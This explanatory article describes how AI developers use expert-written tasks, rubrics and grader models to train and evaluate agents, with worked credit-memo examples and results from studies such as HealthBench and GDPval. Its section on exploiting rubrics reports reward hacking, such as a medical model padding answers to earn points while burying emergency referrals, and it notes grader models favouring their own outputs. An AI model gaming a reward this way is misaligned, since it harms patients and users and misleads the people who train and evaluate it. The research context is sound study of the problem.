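# How companies use human experts to train and supervise AI agents

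## How human judgement reaches an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a spreadsheet or a code editor. Companies that build agents hire doctors, lawyers, bankers and other professionals to set tasks for the agents, write the rules for scoring their work, and check what they do once they are in use. The agent does the job the professional used to do. One phrase for this change is that the human role moves into the "agentic layer", the set of agents that now sits between a company's records and the people who used to work with those records directly.

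A bank might want an agent to write its credit memos, the documents on which it bases its lending decisions. *Writing Effective Credit Memos & Loan Narratives*, a training firm's guide for bank staff, describes a credit memo as an accurate and complete snapshot of the applicant and the request. In the United States, federal guidelines determine part of the content. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, quotes them in its 2026 handbook, *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management*. Under the guidelines, the loan file should identify the loan's purpose and source of repayment, and assess whether the borrower can repay on time. The bank should also weigh the borrower's overall finances, any guarantor and collateral, and "the borrower's character and willingness to repay as agreed".

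PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reported that banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists what a model can do for a commercial loan: enter the borrower's accounts into the bank's standard layout, pick out the covenants (the promises a borrower makes in the loan contract), research the industry, compare the firm with its peers, and draft the memo. An agent does these tasks in a loop, using the result of each step to choose the next. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from the AI developer Anthropic, warns that mistakes can compound in this process. For example, if an agent copies the wrong revenue figure, every ratio it later calculates from that figure will also be wrong.

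### What a reward does

A model trained on large amounts of text can already write something that looks like a credit memo. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it aims to make the model useful, reliable and safe. Some of it teaches the model to imitate good examples. A growing part is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and receives a score, called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

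In this method, the policy is the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing the next action. The environment is the simulated setting in which the agent practises, including its tasks, tools and scoring method. The bank's environment might hold the files of a few hundred invented borrowers, a working spreadsheet, a text editor and, hardest to provide, a way to score the finished memo.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, reduces the adjustment to a product of two terms:

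Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s. The term with ∇ gives the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. Ψ is a single number for how good the action was. Training makes the action more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. In this kind of training, a banker's knowledge of lending can affect the model only through Ψ.

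In practice, Ψ is usually a comparison. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses a common method in which the policy attempts the same task several times. The method takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the agent writes four memos on one borrower, and they earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.25, so the best memo gets about +1.2 and the worst about −1.6. Training then encourages the choices behind the 0.8 memo and discourages those behind the 0.1 memo. The 0.5 memo gets zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages its choices.

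A policy therefore learns nothing from a task when all its attempts get the same reward. Bansal and colleagues calculate how often that happens when the only possible scores are pass and fail. If the policy passes one time in ten and makes eight attempts, the chance that all eight get the same score is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or 43%. Nearly half of the practice on such a task is wasted, and the waste is greatest where the policy is weakest, so a beginner would learn little from an expert who only approved or rejected its memos, even if the verdicts were sound.

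### Four places for a person to stand

The most direct way for an expert to contribute is to write the memo. A banker receives a borrower's file and writes the memo that he or she would have sent to the credit committee, and the developer trains the model to reproduce it. The model is trained on the whole text, including the order of the headings, and this training uses no reward. The AI developer pays for the work, or the bank does if it is adapting a model for its own use. Payment usually goes through a data vendor, a company that recruits experts and sells their tasks, rubrics and environments to AI developers. The banker is then an expert contractor, a professional who works by the hour or the task and usually has no employee status. Post-training often begins with imitation and then adds reinforcement learning, as Bansal and colleagues did. Imitation is expensive because a careful memo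 takes an expert a long time to write, and it shows the model one good memo without showing what would have spoiled it.

Judging a memo takes less time than writing one. An expert can give a preference rating by choosing the better of two answers, or write a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria for what a good answer contains and what counts against it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfalls, and treats an answer that omits something essential as invalid. For the bank, a stated source of repayment might be essential and a comparison with similar firms important, while repeating the borrower's own sales forecast without comment would be a pitfall. The weights also show what the rubric's writers consider less important. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026) tests AI-made banking documents, including five credit papers, and follows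 the way senior bankers review work. Its rubric gives consistency and auditability a weight of 20 and visual quality a weight of 5.

The same parties pay and earn as with written examples, but the model receives only a number for each attempt, not the expert's prose. The expert's judgement can be reused, because a grader model, meaning an AI model that applies a rubric or compares two answers in place of a person, can score attempts day and night. Any mistake in the rubric is applied just as widely. Bansal and colleagues, who work at the investment firm Vanguard, designed their rubric around roughly 100 examples that experts had graded, and then trained on 79,000 questions. The experiment shows that a small amount of expert grading can support training on a much larger set of questions, but these were general questions unrelated to finance, so it is little evidence that the same approach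 would work as well for loans.

A credit officer who checks an agent's drafts becomes involved after the agent has been trained. *The future is agentic*, a McKinsey article that includes an interview with Deutsche Bank's chief risk officer, Marcus Chromik, describes an unnamed financial institution where agents draft risk analyses of corporate clients. The agents flag missing information and departures from policy, and a credit officer must review each draft, and edit it where needed, before it becomes final. McKinsey, which advises banks on such projects, reports a 50% time saving but does not explain how it was measured. The officer is employed to protect the bank, not to teach the model, and the corrections may never reach the model. The bank could use them as training data if it kept each draft with its corrected version, and Chromik does speak of capturing the insights of experienced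 officers. Otherwise, the agent may well repeat mistakes the officer has already corrected.

The last way people contribute their judgement is by using the product. A user signal is evidence of quality taken from what users do, such as accepting, deleting or complaining about the product's output. Users aren't paid for these signals, and often they or their employers are paying for the product. A single signal is hard to interpret, since a deleted paragraph may have been false, dull or too long. But the signals are plentiful and come from real work. Anthropic advises developers to turn the failures that users report into test cases, and the makers of the code editor Cursor have gone further by building a training loop from user behaviour.

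One action can count in two of these ways. When the credit officer strikes out a paragraph, the bank gets a safer memo, and the company that sells the agent gets a user signal if its contract with the bank allows it to see the edit.

### Why code came first

Programming was the first kind of professional work in which reinforcement learning had a large success, mainly because a computer can run a program and check the result. Anthropic describes the check as "does the code run and do the tests pass?" Its guide gives the example of an agent that has to fix a login system that lets people in when they leave the password blank. One test submits an empty password, another submits none at all, and the system must reject both. No one has to read the fix to score it. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified works the same way, using real problem reports from popular Python projects. A solution passes only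 if it fixes the failing tests without breaking any others. Models' scores on it rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year.

Code also needed human judgement, but AI developers did not have to commission it. Programmers had been writing tests for decades and had published many of them along with their code, so their judgement was already available in a form that a machine could apply. Tests do not cover everything a good programmer cares about, however. Anthropic notes that developers typically add a rubric for the overall quality of the code, because a program can pass every test and still be hard to maintain.

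No comparable stock of tests exists for credit memos. *The More the Better?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 300 credit memos of about 1,100 words each, checking every memo against six written requirements. A short script could catch some of the defects, such as a memo that lists monthly income as NT$23,200 but later bases a ratio on NT$46,900. Other defects are explained and internally consistent but contradict facts elsewhere in the memo, so a reviewer has to keep the whole document in mind to notice them. Testing reviewers on real memos would be harder because those arrive without labels. Here, a program had generated the memos from public credit card records, so the researchers could label each requirement on each memo as met or not.

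Checking facts one by one is laborious but possible. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) had AI agents write a related kind of document, research memos of 900 to 1,200 words on listed companies. Those by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, contained 63 separate claims on average. Even if every claim in a loan memo is true, the memo can still be bad because it leaves out a customer who accounts for half of the borrower's sales, or mentions that customer in passing and recommends the loan anyway. The OCC's handbook lists common weaknesses in loans, such as a speculative purpose or repayment that depends heavily on projected cash flows, but cautions examiners that almost any loan may have some of them. The examiner has to judge how much each one matters, given the borrower's finances and the state of its industry. Banks pay senior credit officers mostly for this judgement,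 which has no set procedure.

Whether the borrower repays is a poor test of a loan memo, because repayment takes years, a sound memo can precede a default, and the loans that the bank turned down never produce a result. A legal brief has much the same problem. Software can confirm that the cited cases exist, but the judge's ruling comes months later and depends on much besides the brief.

So firms pay professionals to create the missing test. Work that needs expert judgement can also contain parts that a machine can check, such as the arithmetic in a memo. For research agents, Anthropic recommends exact matching where a question has one correct answer and a rubric for the rest, with frequent comparison of the rubric's scores against expert judgement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites one experiment in which training on both kinds of reward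 did better than training on either alone. The bank should therefore use a script to check the ratios, so that its experts can spend their time on the parts that require judgement.

### From picture labels to bankers

Paid human judgement for AI began with much simpler work. Around 2010, researchers built large collections of labelled photographs, the best known being ImageNet, by paying people small sums through Amazon's marketplace Mechanical Turk. A worker looked at a picture and decided whether it showed, for example, a particular breed of dog. Almost anyone could do this, and researchers corrected individual mistakes by having several workers vote on the same picture. Such work still exists. Axios' *New gig alert* reported in October 2025 that Uber had announced a scheme for its drivers to earn money from simple AI tasks when they were not driving.

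A reply to an open question has no correct label, so chatbot developers asked people for preference ratings instead. They trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply a person would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. Lambert recounts that the method became widely known with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. It suited the questions of that time, because any careful reader could judge the replies, but it is poorly suited to credit memos. Someone who has never made a loan will probably choose whichever of two memos on the same borrower reads better, and training will then produce memos that read well.

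During 2024 and 2025, developers turned to people who did the work for a living. By October 2025, according to Axios, the San Francisco startup Mercor was paying doctors, lawyers and others to train AI to perform like human professionals. OpenAI was reportedly working with Juilliard music students on a model that composes, and with former investment bankers on models for Wall Street's entry-level work. For entry-level work such as drafting credit memos, a former banker can add knowledge of how a senior colleague would have marked the draft, but a developer can use that knowledge at scale only once it is in a form that a grader model can apply.

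## Expert-written scoring rules as the reward

When no script can check the work, the scoring rules usually take the form of a rubric, which an expert writes along with a task. The model being trained attempts the task, a grader model marks each attempt against each criterion in the rubric, and software turns the marks into the reward.

### From criteria to a push

A usable rubric takes considerable work to write. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at the data vendor Surge AI, where the authors work. An expert drafts a task and a reference answer, then uses that answer to help write the rubric. A second expert reviews it, and a senior reviewer steps in if the two disagree. Before writing any criteria, the rubric writers read several models' answers and restate in their own words what the user wants and why. For example, if someone who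 is fluently summarising a Spanish economics article asks for help with their Spanish, a rubric based only on the literal request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary, and training would then produce more such lists.

The grader model also has to apply each criterion correctly. To test this, the author marks an answer by hand and checks that the grader gives the same verdict, then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the grader's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader counted "his heart" as a violation. The author had to specify that alliteration means repeating stressed consonants at the start of words. For a credit memo, a criterion such as "discusses the industry" would be too loose, since a lenient grader might pass a memo with only one sentence on the industry.

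The bank's rubric might give +5 for identifying a credible source of repayment, +3 for comparing the borrower with similar firms and +2 for proposing sensible covenants. It might give −4 for a serious error, presenting the borrower's own sales forecast as though the bank had checked it. The usual reward is the points earned divided by the most points available:

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ⁺wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion applies to the memo and 0 if it does not. The lower sum counts only the positive weights, which come to 10. Suppose the policy writes four memos on the same borrower:

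| Memo | Repayment (+5) | Similar firms (+3) | Covenants (+2) | Unchecked forecast (−4) | Score | Difference from mean | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | no | 1.0 | +0.35 | +1.2 |
| B | yes | yes | no | no | 0.8 | +0.15 | +0.5 |
| C | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.6 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| D | no | no | yes | no | 0.2 | −0.45 | −1.5 |

The mean score is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.30. The push is Ψ in the earlier formula. The method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and it is convenient because nobody has to decide what counts as a good score. A memo that scores 0.6 is slightly below average in this group but would be above average in a weaker one.

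Memo C shows the drawback of that convenience. It meets every positive criterion but commits the serious error, and training hardly changes how likely the model is to write it. If memo A had been as poor as memo D, the mean would have been 0.45, and training would have reinforced memo C. GRPO applies the same push to the whole text, so the sentence with the unchecked forecast would have become more likely along with the good sentences around it. Training has to correct this over many groups. Memos with the error score 0.4 lower than they would have without it, so the model should gradually make the error less often.

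Jin, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, tried to speed this up in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026). They were training a model to write small web applications. Their software traces each failure to the lines of code that probably caused it. If the attempt was below average, training discourages those lines up to three times as strongly as normal. If it was above average, only the other lines get extra encouragement.

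The policy learns nothing from a group of identical scores, and it also learns nothing from a criterion on which every answer in the group scores the same. If every memo names the borrower, a criterion for naming the borrower adds the same amount to each score and to the mean, so it cancels out when the mean is subtracted. It affects training only if some memo omits the name.

Experts therefore have to test for things the model gets right some of the time. Surge's experts try their tasks on leading models as they write them and adjust the difficulty. In June 2026, the best model on a public set of 75 such tasks met every criterion on only 40.4% of them. The individual criteria are easier to meet than that figure suggests. If failures are independent, a model that meets each of 20 criteria 95% of the time will meet all 20 only 36% of the time. Partial credit keeps such tasks useful even for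 a weak model, because an attempt that meets 28 of 30 criteria gets a higher reward than one that meets 15.

### Two experiments with expert rubrics

Mehta and colleagues used about 900 of these tasks to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Business writing (39%) and scheduling (22%) were the most common types of task, and a typical task had 19 criteria. GPT-5 mini graded the answers. The reward was the fraction of criteria that an answer met, with no weights and no penalties.

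On similar tasks held out of training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, close to the 73.9% scored by a Qwen3 model about 60 times larger that had not had this training. Two outside tests are better evidence, because other people wrote their tasks and rubrics. The trained model rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF, Meta's test of instruction-following, and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, which uses longer conversations. Although the training tasks were all single requests, the model's pass rate on MultiChallenge tasks that require remembering earlier instructions nearly doubled, from 23.6% to 45.7%. Mehta and colleagues suspect that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive in one message or several.

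The paper also reports on CoreCraft, Surge's simulation of a company, where, unlike in the work above, an agent uses tools. It handles customer support with the company's own software. Here the training used GLM 4.6, a much larger open model, which made 16 attempts at each task. Its pass rate on new CoreCraft tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. On Toolathlon, an outside test with quite different tasks, such as managing servers and synchronising databases, it rose from 18.8% to 25.6%.

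Surge sells training data, so it has an interest in these results, but the gains on outside tests make them hard to dismiss as sales material. The small-model experiment is good evidence that training on rubrics works. It is weak evidence that experts have to write them, because it was a single run and had no comparison model trained on the same tasks with machine-written rubrics. The nearest comparison comes from Meta's researchers, who trained a model on human-written tasks with machine-written rubrics and gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF. Surge's model, trained with expert-written rubrics, gained 8.4 points. The models and training methods differed, and Mehta and colleagues call the comparison only suggestive.

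The experiment by Bansal and colleagues comes from Vanguard, which sells investment funds and advice and would use such rubrics rather than sell them. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to do one small step of an agent's work, rewriting a user's question as a search query. Experts graded roughly 100 examples on whether the documents retrieved by the rewritten query answered the question, and explained their grades. The researchers condensed these explanations into four weighted criteria: keeping the user's intent (0.35), keeping the important names and dates (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being a clean, searchable query (0.15). The reward combined this rubric with an automatic score for how well the search worked, and the rubric counted for between 15% and 45% of the total.

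The main measure was how often a passage containing the answer appeared among the top three results:

| Method | Answer in top three | Groups with differing rewards |
|---|---|---|
| User's question, unchanged | 71.9% | – |
| Trained on a pass-or-fail reward | 68.0% | 6.5% |
| Trained on a graded automatic score | 71.9% | 41.4% |
| Trained on that score plus the expert rubric | 74.0% | 44.6% |

The paper's headline result is a six-point gain over training with the pass-or-fail reward. But that training had made searches worse than leaving the question unchanged, so the gain over the unchanged question is two points. The six-point difference also may not be due to the reward alone, because the training software replaced groups with identical rewards in the graded runs but not in the pass-or-fail run.

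The last two rows of the table are more informative. Adding the experts' criteria changed what the policy learned, but barely changed how many groups had differing rewards, and so how often the policy had something to learn from. The rubric also made the policy less dependent on the exact setting it had trained in. When a policy trained to get the answer into the top ten results was tested on the top three, its success rate fell by 3.0 points if it had trained without the rubric and by at most 0.4 if it had trained with it. Two outside grader models that saw no rubric also rated the rubric-trained policy's final answers slightly higher, at about 0.755 against 0.743 on a scale from 0 to 1.

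Still, a language model might well have proposed the criteria "keep the user's intent" and "keep the names" without experts, but Bansal and colleagues did not test this.

### Whether a model could write the rubric

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, compared human-written and machine-written rubrics directly, although for judging answers rather than for training. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same request, along with which answer people had preferred. A grader model had to pick the preferred answer with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, or with a rubric that people had written. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 38.8% of the time without a rubric, 57.8% with its own and 84.9% with the human one. Mehta and colleagues cite the gap of roughly 27 points between the model's own rubric and the human one in favour of experts. Across the seven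 grader models, this gap ranged from 22 to 28 points.

One request in the collection reads, in full, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human-written rubric required the model to point out that the interest rate was missing and ask for it. The machine-written rubric checked the arithmetic under an assumed rate, so the grader rejected an answer that asked for the rate and accepted one that made up a rate of 3%.

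Using more computation to write rubrics did not raise scores. GPT-4o mini scored 48.0% when it wrote four rubrics per request and 46.8% when it wrote thirty-two. The graders were not the main cause of the low scores, since people also did badly with machine-written rubrics. On a sample of 100 pairs, human judges chose the preferred answer 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini.

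The 27 points probably exaggerate what is at stake in ordinary training, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. That is why some graders without a rubric did worse than chance. The rubric writers were nine annotators, a mix of practitioners and doctoral students in computer science and related fields, working mostly on general chat, code and science. The study compares people with models, so it is indirect evidence about bankers or doctors. There is some evidence about doctors in *RubricRAG* (2026), where Dhole and Agichtein found that machine-written rubrics caught some of the general intent of human ones but missed their detailed clinical criteria.

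Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), at Fudan University and the social media company Xiaohongshu, got much better results from machine-written rubrics in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*. A model that is simply asked for a rubric tends to fall back on clarity and coherence, so they had the model research the question first. Over several rounds of searches, it collected the facts that a good answer would need and the mistakes that answers tend to make, then turned its notes into short yes-or-no criteria. On a question about whether artificial turf damages the lungs, for instance, GPT-5's rubric gave credit for stating how much air a player breathes.

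Mei and colleagues trained copies of one model, based on Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 questions and varied only the source of the rubrics. ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench test long research answers, while GPQA and MMLU-Pro are difficult multiple-choice exams.

| Source of the rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 69.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 | 73.8 |
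| The benchmarks' own rubrics | 73.2 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 74.8 |
| Gemini | 71.7 | 41.5 | 57.3 | 75.0 |
| The policy itself, third round | 72.4 | 39.5 | 55.8 | 78.0 |

The policy in the last row wrote the rubrics for its own training and wrote them again after each round. Its 3,000 training examples are the same 1,000 questions used three times. Rival models in the study used between 16,000 and 90,000 examples and mostly scored lower.

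Mei and colleagues describe the benchmarks' own rubrics as expert-written. If that is accurate, model-written rubrics matched or beat the experts' rubrics. But the benchmarks' rubrics average 9 criteria of 27 words each, while GPT-5's average 24 criteria of 5 words each, and short criteria are easier for a grader to apply. Nobody asked experts to write two dozen short, checkable criteria for these questions, and rubrics they wrote that way might have beaten the models'.

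Letting a policy write its own rubrics also stops working after a while. Mei and colleagues kept going with a larger model, and after the fourth round its average score on research tasks had fallen from 51.3 to 22.7. In the fifth round it stopped learning altogether. Each round's rubrics came from a model that the previous round's rubrics had already distorted. A warning sign appeared in the third round, when the share of attempts with a reward of almost exactly 0 or 1 jumped from 5% to 20%. Mei and colleagues propose stopping when that happens.

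The results of Zhang and Mei can be reconciled. Zhang and colleagues counted verdicts on single, difficult pairs, while training combines thousands of comparisons, most of them easier. Random mistakes in the rubrics partly cancel out across those comparisons, but recurring mistakes don't. If no rubric penalises an invented interest rate, the policy will learn that inventing one is acceptable.

An experiment at Handshake AI, another data vendor, fits this explanation. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, built a pipeline that drafts five rubrics for a task and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds criteria for whatever the rubric missed and removes any that an evasive answer could satisfy. They ranked the same eight answers to each task with these rubrics and with expert-written ones. The correlation between the rankings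 averaged 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Even so, training a model on 1,204 health questions with the machine-written rubrics raised its score on other questions, graded against physician-written criteria, by 20.5%. *RubricArmor* (2026) likewise reports that training on 2,000 ordinary chat requests with machine-written rubrics improved all three models.

The Handshake experiment still involved experts, since the pipeline had access to human-written example answers to the health questions. It also didn't include a model trained on the physicians' own rubrics, so it is unknown how much more those would have added. The old weakness remained too, as the pipeline was right only 59.8% of the time on *RubricBench* pairs where the rubric gave clearly different scores. The pipeline ran on GPT-5.1, and a newer model may do better.

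Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve the machine's drafts, which still takes far less time than starting from scratch. This advice serves the interests of a company that recruits experts, but the correlation of 0.43 also supports it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a way to use experts without asking them for rubrics. The method takes existing good human writing, such as published papers and prize-winning fiction, and searches for criteria that distinguish it from the model's writing. The resulting rubrics improved the model's writing, though the researchers say the rubrics do not yet fully capture expert quality.

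It probably makes sense for the bank to have a model draft the rubric and pay senior credit officers to add what the draft leaves out. This is a smaller job than writing a rubric from scratch, but a harder one, because the whole job is noticing what is missing.

### How models exploit a rubric

Any rubric leaves something out, and models often learn to exploit the omission during training. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without getting better at what its designers wanted to measure. Reward hacking also happens with user signals in live products.

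*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026), a paper that came partly out of an internship at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, documents this problem in medicine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with the usual reward, points earned divided by points available. A separate grader model scored its answers on two sets of criteria from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations. The score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the detailed checklists for each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a set of criteria that physicians had agreed were important, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

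The trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters in response to just "My baby has a fever" and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in text. In another case, it wrote more than 2,000 characters before the advice to call 911. Two grader models that weren't given a rubric rated the untrained model's medical answers higher, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In a repeat of the experiment, most of the damage occurred within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

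This happens because points are interchangeable. Getting an emergency decision right may earn as many points as a reminder to drink water, which is far easier to write. The researchers demonstrated this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy could therefore increase its reward by dropping the decision and adding a medical term.

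Making the model's answers 42% shorter did not restore the score on the physicians' criteria, which only reached 27.1. Changing the weights, which is probably what most experts would try, left it at 25.3. A penalty for drifting away from the original model restored the score only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

The proposed fix, ProRubric, helped by changing how points are added up. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the work, and a group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. A model sorts the criteria once, before training.

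In the bank's rubric, one group could combine the source of repayment with the ban on unchecked forecasts, and the other could combine the comparison with similar firms and the covenants. Each group's weight would be the sum of its items' absolute weights, 9 for the first and 5 for the second. Memo A would still score 1.0, but memo B would score 0.64, memo C 0.36 and memo D zero. The push against memo C, which has the serious error, would grow from −0.2 to −0.4. A failure clause could cover a memo that never makes clear whether the bank should lend, which is the banking equivalent of the buried referral.

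In the medical experiment, ProRubric raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the score on the detailed checklists. This was still far below the model's score of 54.1 before training. Points still add up across groups, so a policy can offset a failed group with points from another. ProRubric's added complexity may also be unnecessary in medicine, because having the grader read the whole checklist and give one overall score reached 36.7.

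Researchers disagree about how much the criteria themselves are at fault. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Mahmoud and colleagues found the same reversal earlier in 2026 and attributed it to rubrics that omit important mistakes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes it to how the scores for individual criteria are added up. Its best evidence is a run that grouped the original criteria without rewording them and recovered about a third of the loss. Grouping did not recover the other two thirds, so Mahmoud and colleagues may be partly right.

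The training rubrics came from an automatically generated collection, so the experiment doesn't show whether rubrics written by doctors would have led to the same collapse. But physicians wrote both sets of test criteria, and the worse answers still scored higher on their detailed checklists. Having experts write the rubric evidently doesn't prevent this problem if the reward lets many minor points make up for a poor main decision.

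The effect also depends on the kind of work. With the ordinary reward, the equivalent score fell by 11 points in science and rose by 16 in writing. The drop was largest in medicine because an answer could meet many of the criteria by mentioning something. A credit memo also exists to support a single decision, so it is at similar risk if its rubric contains items like "mentions the collateral".

Some requirements can limit the whole score instead of being added into it. Jin and colleagues check whether a web application runs before any grader applies the rubric, and an application that doesn't run scores at most 0.1. Together with their other changes, this raised their model's pass rate on a test of web applications by 14 points. The bank's script for checking ratios could work the same way and reject any memo that fails.

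The model that scored highest on the physicians' criteria was trained without a reward, by imitating written answers from the same medical collection. It reached 66.3, well above both the untrained model and ProRubric. In science, however, imitation lowered the model's score on graduate-level questions by 5 points, while both kinds of rubric reward raised it by about 3.

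## How far experts agree with one another and with machine graders

If a rubric's author has an eccentric view of the job, changing how the points are added up won't fix it. The only way to find out whether the view is eccentric is to ask other experts. OpenAI has collected professional judgement on a large scale, from physicians for HealthBench (May 2025) and from people in 44 occupations for GDPval (September 2025). It reportedly also collects it from former investment bankers who work on its finance models. HealthBench and GDPval are tests rather than training material, but they depend on the same kind of judgement as the rewards used in training.

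### Physicians on medical answers

HealthBench consists of 5,000 realistic medical conversations in 49 languages, covering 26 specialties. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create them. OpenAI calculates one score from each conversation's own checklist and another, HealthBench Consensus, from criteria that at least two physicians have validated.

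The two scores can rank models differently. These are three of the results that OpenAI published alongside its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download:

| Model | Full HealthBench | HealthBench Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 88.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5 | 82.6 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 92.8 |

gpt-oss-20b beats GPT-4o by ten points on the full checklists but loses by six on the criteria that several doctors endorsed. These consensus criteria are probably more basic, which would explain why every model scores so well on them. Still, most of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 comes from criteria that did not need a second doctor's approval, which will include both sound medicine and individual doctors' preferences.

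In April 2026 OpenAI released a newer version, HealthBench Professional, for the tasks clinicians do at work. About a third of its examples come from physicians deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses. Becker's reported in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, while the ordinary GPT-5.4 scored 48.1. Physicians who wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7. By July, the top score listed on LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* page was 60.5, for GPT-5.6 Sol.

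OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, which is a reason for some caution. Even so, the physicians' score of 43.7 is odd. If doctors agreed closely about what an answer should contain, a doctor with unlimited time ought to satisfy most of another doctor's checklist. The physicians may have left out things they considered too obvious to write down, or they may have disagreed with the checklist. The score alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the difference matters to a developer that trains on such checklists.

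### Professionals on one another's work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measures disagreement more directly. OpenAI recruited experts with at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. Candidates had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten applicants contributed tasks. Each expert wrote up a piece of work from their own career as a request, with the necessary files and a finished version. Reviewers then checked each task, including someone from the same occupation who confirmed that a colleague could do it with the files provided. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and a typical one takes an expert about seven hours.

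For 220 of these tasks, other members of the occupation compared the human's work with the models'. They saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled results, and ranked the results. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally gave its own name. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, so a grader's preference between them could depend on how much the grader cares about layout.

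To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a number: 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders H₁ and H₂ is then

A = E[1 − |H₁ − H₂|]

where E means the average over all comparisons. Two graders who pick opposite winners get 0, and a win paired with a tie gets 0.5. Human graders averaged 70.8%. OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, and it agreed with the humans 65.7% of the time.

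The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because two graders tossing coins would agree half the time. Human agreement is 20.8 points above that level, and the automated grader's is 15.7 points above it, about three-quarters as much.

Chance agreement is also higher when one side usually wins. GPT-4o beat the human in only 12.5% of comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who picked GPT-4o at random 12.5% of the time and the human the rest of the time would agree on 78% of comparisons. This helps to explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues did not use the standard statistics that correct for chance, which they considered less suitable for scores of this kind. The raw percentages therefore make experts look more unanimous than they are, at least in one-sided comparisons.

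A verdict of "worse than the human" can cover anything from a harmful mistake to a matter of taste. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they judged the model's work to be better in about 23% of their ratings. In roughly 3%, they judged it catastrophic, meaning dangerous or harmful in real use. In most of the rest, they judged it usable but weaker, or simply bad.

The automated grader agreed least with humans on the work of capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. This weakness matters because a developer would mostly use such a grader on its own newest models. OpenAI still recommends human experts and does not regard the grader as a full substitute for them.

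Human experts are slow, however. On average, graders needed 109 minutes to assess a task's results for the first time, against 404 minutes to do the work from scratch. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated what happens if a professional tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result, and redoes the job whenever the model's work is not better than a human's. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

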